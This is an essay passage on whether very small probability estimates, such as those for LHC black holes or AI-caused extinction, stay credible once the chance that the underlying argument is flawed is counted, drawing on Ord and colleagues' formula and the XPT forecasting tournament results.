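Someone could sincerely believe a tiny estimate and still be far too confident, as physicists found when they had to show that a particle collider wouldn't destroy the Earth.

Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40, which is far below Monton's cutoff. The paper objects that the chance of an error in the physics or the calculation is much larger than 10^-40.

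Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

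Flaws in expert work are common enough to affect how far very small estimates can be trusted. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dose error, even though such errors can kill. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left one particle's contribution out of their model.

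The same formula applies to AI. Suppose an argument gives a risk of 2 × 10^-7, which was Thorstad's estimate, but has a 1% chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, suppose the risk is 3%, which was the median answer for extinction by 2100 among the XPT's AI experts. Then:

P(X) = 0.0000002 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0003

The total is about 1 in 3,300, which is 1,500 times the original estimate of 2 × 10^-7 and about three times Buffon's cutoff. Less than a thousandth of the total comes from the original argument, so lowering that estimate further would make almost no difference.

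The result also barely changes if the argument concludes that extinction is impossible. An XPT participant who answered zero because of such an argument, but admitted a 1% chance that it was wrong, would end up with the same 1 in 3,300.

People who give a personal probability may already have allowed for their own mistakes, in which case correcting for them again would count them twice. But if they have, a total of 2 × 10^-7 requires them to be very confident that catastrophe would be unlikely even if their argument failed. If the argument has a 1% chance of failing, the risk in that case could be no higher than 1 in 50,000.

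### How large is the risk if the argument fails?

The weakest part of the calculation is the 3%, which comes from the XPT's experts. The people who gave the lowest estimates think those experts are wrong, so they have no reason to fall back on the experts' figure when one of their own arguments fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the fallback figure should be for the LHC either.

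Every total in the table starts from an argument that gives a probability of 2 × 10^-7. The 0.12% figure is the median estimate from the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Total if the fallback is 3% | Total if it is 0.12% | Total if it is 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 714,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 4.8 million |
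| 10% | 1 in 333 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 3.6 million |

If the argument against AI extinction has a 1% chance of being wrong, the total probability of extinction stays below one in a million only if the probability in that case is less than about 1 in 12,500. A sceptic might well accept a number that low, because a flaw in the argument isn't evidence of danger.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists argued that its risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter was below 2 × 10^-9 a year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. The argument did contain an error. It relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be here to observe that if it hadn't. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw.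 Their corrected upper limit, which covered all the accelerator risks they considered, was 10^-12 a year, 2,000 times lower than the old limit.

Another objection is that the same step inflates the probability of any strange claim. In Bostrom's story, Pascal thinks the mugger's promise has a 10^-16 chance of being true. If that number replaces 2 × 10^-7 in the formula, and the 1% and 3% stay the same, the answer is still about 1 in 3,300. Nobody would use a 3% fallback for a stranger who claims magic powers, so the choice of fallback has to be justified separately from the formula.

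Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that we can't be completely sure dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. People who worry about AI do describe ways in which it could cause extinction. Much of their disagreement with sceptics is about whether any of these is plausible, so this reply can't settle the fallback either.

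Doubt about the argument behind an estimate as small as 10^-9 nearly always raises the estimate, because it can fall by at most 10^-9 but can rise by almost 1. Doubt has the opposite effect on a very high estimate. Suppose an argument gives a 90% chance of extinction but has a 10% chance of being unsound, in which case the chance of extinction would be 3%. The overall estimate should then fall to about 81%.

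A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can lower the estimate again. The LHC's later safety analysis used three lines of reasoning, each meant to work if the previous ones failed. If two independent arguments against AI extinction each had a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be 1 in 10,000. If the probability of extinction in that case were 3%, this would add 3 in a million to the total, and a third such argument would reduce the addition to 3 in 100 million. But it's hard to find independent arguments about AI. Many reasons for optimism assume that people will notice dangerous behaviour in time, and if that assumption is wrong, they all fail.

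Monton's cutoff of 5 × 10^-16 would be especially hard to reach. Even if the chance of catastrophe were only one in a million should the argument for a low estimate be wrong, the chance of such an error would have to be below 1 in 2 billion to keep the total probability under the cutoff. It's hard to imagine an argument about the future of AI that deserves so much confidence.

### What the forecasters' record can support

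Past accuracy so far gives little reason to trust one group of XPT participants' reasoning over another's. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, small enough to be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

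The table shows how much the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI. It gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened. The first three rows are tests of language models on mathematics problems, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
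| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

These errors are a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on slow AI progress, but they are small in orders of magnitude. The experts' average is about 2.5 times the superforecasters', a difference of 0.40 orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' 2030 median is exactly one in a million, so an adjustment of that size would raise it above that threshold. The same adjustment would raise an estimate of 2 × 10^-7 to only about 5 × 10^-7, which is still below one in a million.

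Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so neither the sceptics nor the people most worried about AI can claim that the better forecasters tended to agree with them.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A method that always predicts no change would also do well on questions about extinction every year, unless extinction happened.

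We can't learn much about the smallest numbers from scoring either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million and another puts it at one in a thousand. If humanity is still here in 2031, the second forecaster's squared error will be 0.000001 and the first's will be even closer to zero. Both will look almost perfect, although their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognise this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, and note that feedback on accuracy is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The next group of XPT questions won't have answers until 2030.

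### Numbers without support

Some people who compare AI risk with Pascal's mugging object to passing laws or changing careers because of estimates based on argument alone. This objection doesn't depend on the size of the probability, so it would also apply to an estimate of 10%.

In a comment on Gregory Lewis's post about one-in-a-million risks, the philosopher Richard Chappell argued that a probability isn't Pascalian if it is reasonably large or if good evidence supports it. If detailed observations showed that a new asteroid-tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he thinks we should take that number at face value. He distrusts probabilities that someone has more or less made up, because they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He suggests giving them much less weight, especially when they come with claims of enormous impact.

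Two probabilities of similar size can differ greatly in how well they are supported. In the old French lottery, the chance of naming all five numbers was 1 in 43,949,268. The median estimate for AI extinction in the odds format was 1 in 30 million. Anyone can verify the lottery figure by counting the combinations, but the extinction estimate changed by almost six orders of magnitude when the institute rewrote the question.

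Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, think estimates of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. One problem is that there are no past cases to count. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that any single event belongs to many classes, each of which may give a different probability. If we treat humanity as a typical hominin species, with a lifespan of around a million years, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 10,000 per century. We could also treat AI as one more invention, and no invention has caused human extinction, but neither class is clearly the right one.

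*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the choice of reference class isn't really a problem. On its account, people construct probabilities with models, so there needn't be one true probability that the right class would reveal. The model's predictions should instead be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. That standard works well for weather forecasts, but a model of human extinction makes almost no predictions that can be checked.

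*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Grace doesn't consider researchers' estimates highly reliable, and thinks they are often a better reason to study the problem urgently than to act on the exact figures.

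A sceptic who rejects the experts' 3% as a guess can't then use the estimate of 2 × 10^-7, which is equally untested, to place the risk below a cutoff.

Lewis agreed with much of Chappell's comment but preferred to account for weak evidence in the estimate itself. Someone who finds the case for AI extinction outlandish could lower the usual figures, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then treat the result like any other probability. Dividing the experts' 3% by 100 gives 3 in 10,000, which is still above Buffon's cutoff. Dividing it by 1,000 gives 3 in 100,000, which is below that cutoff but 30 times one in a million.
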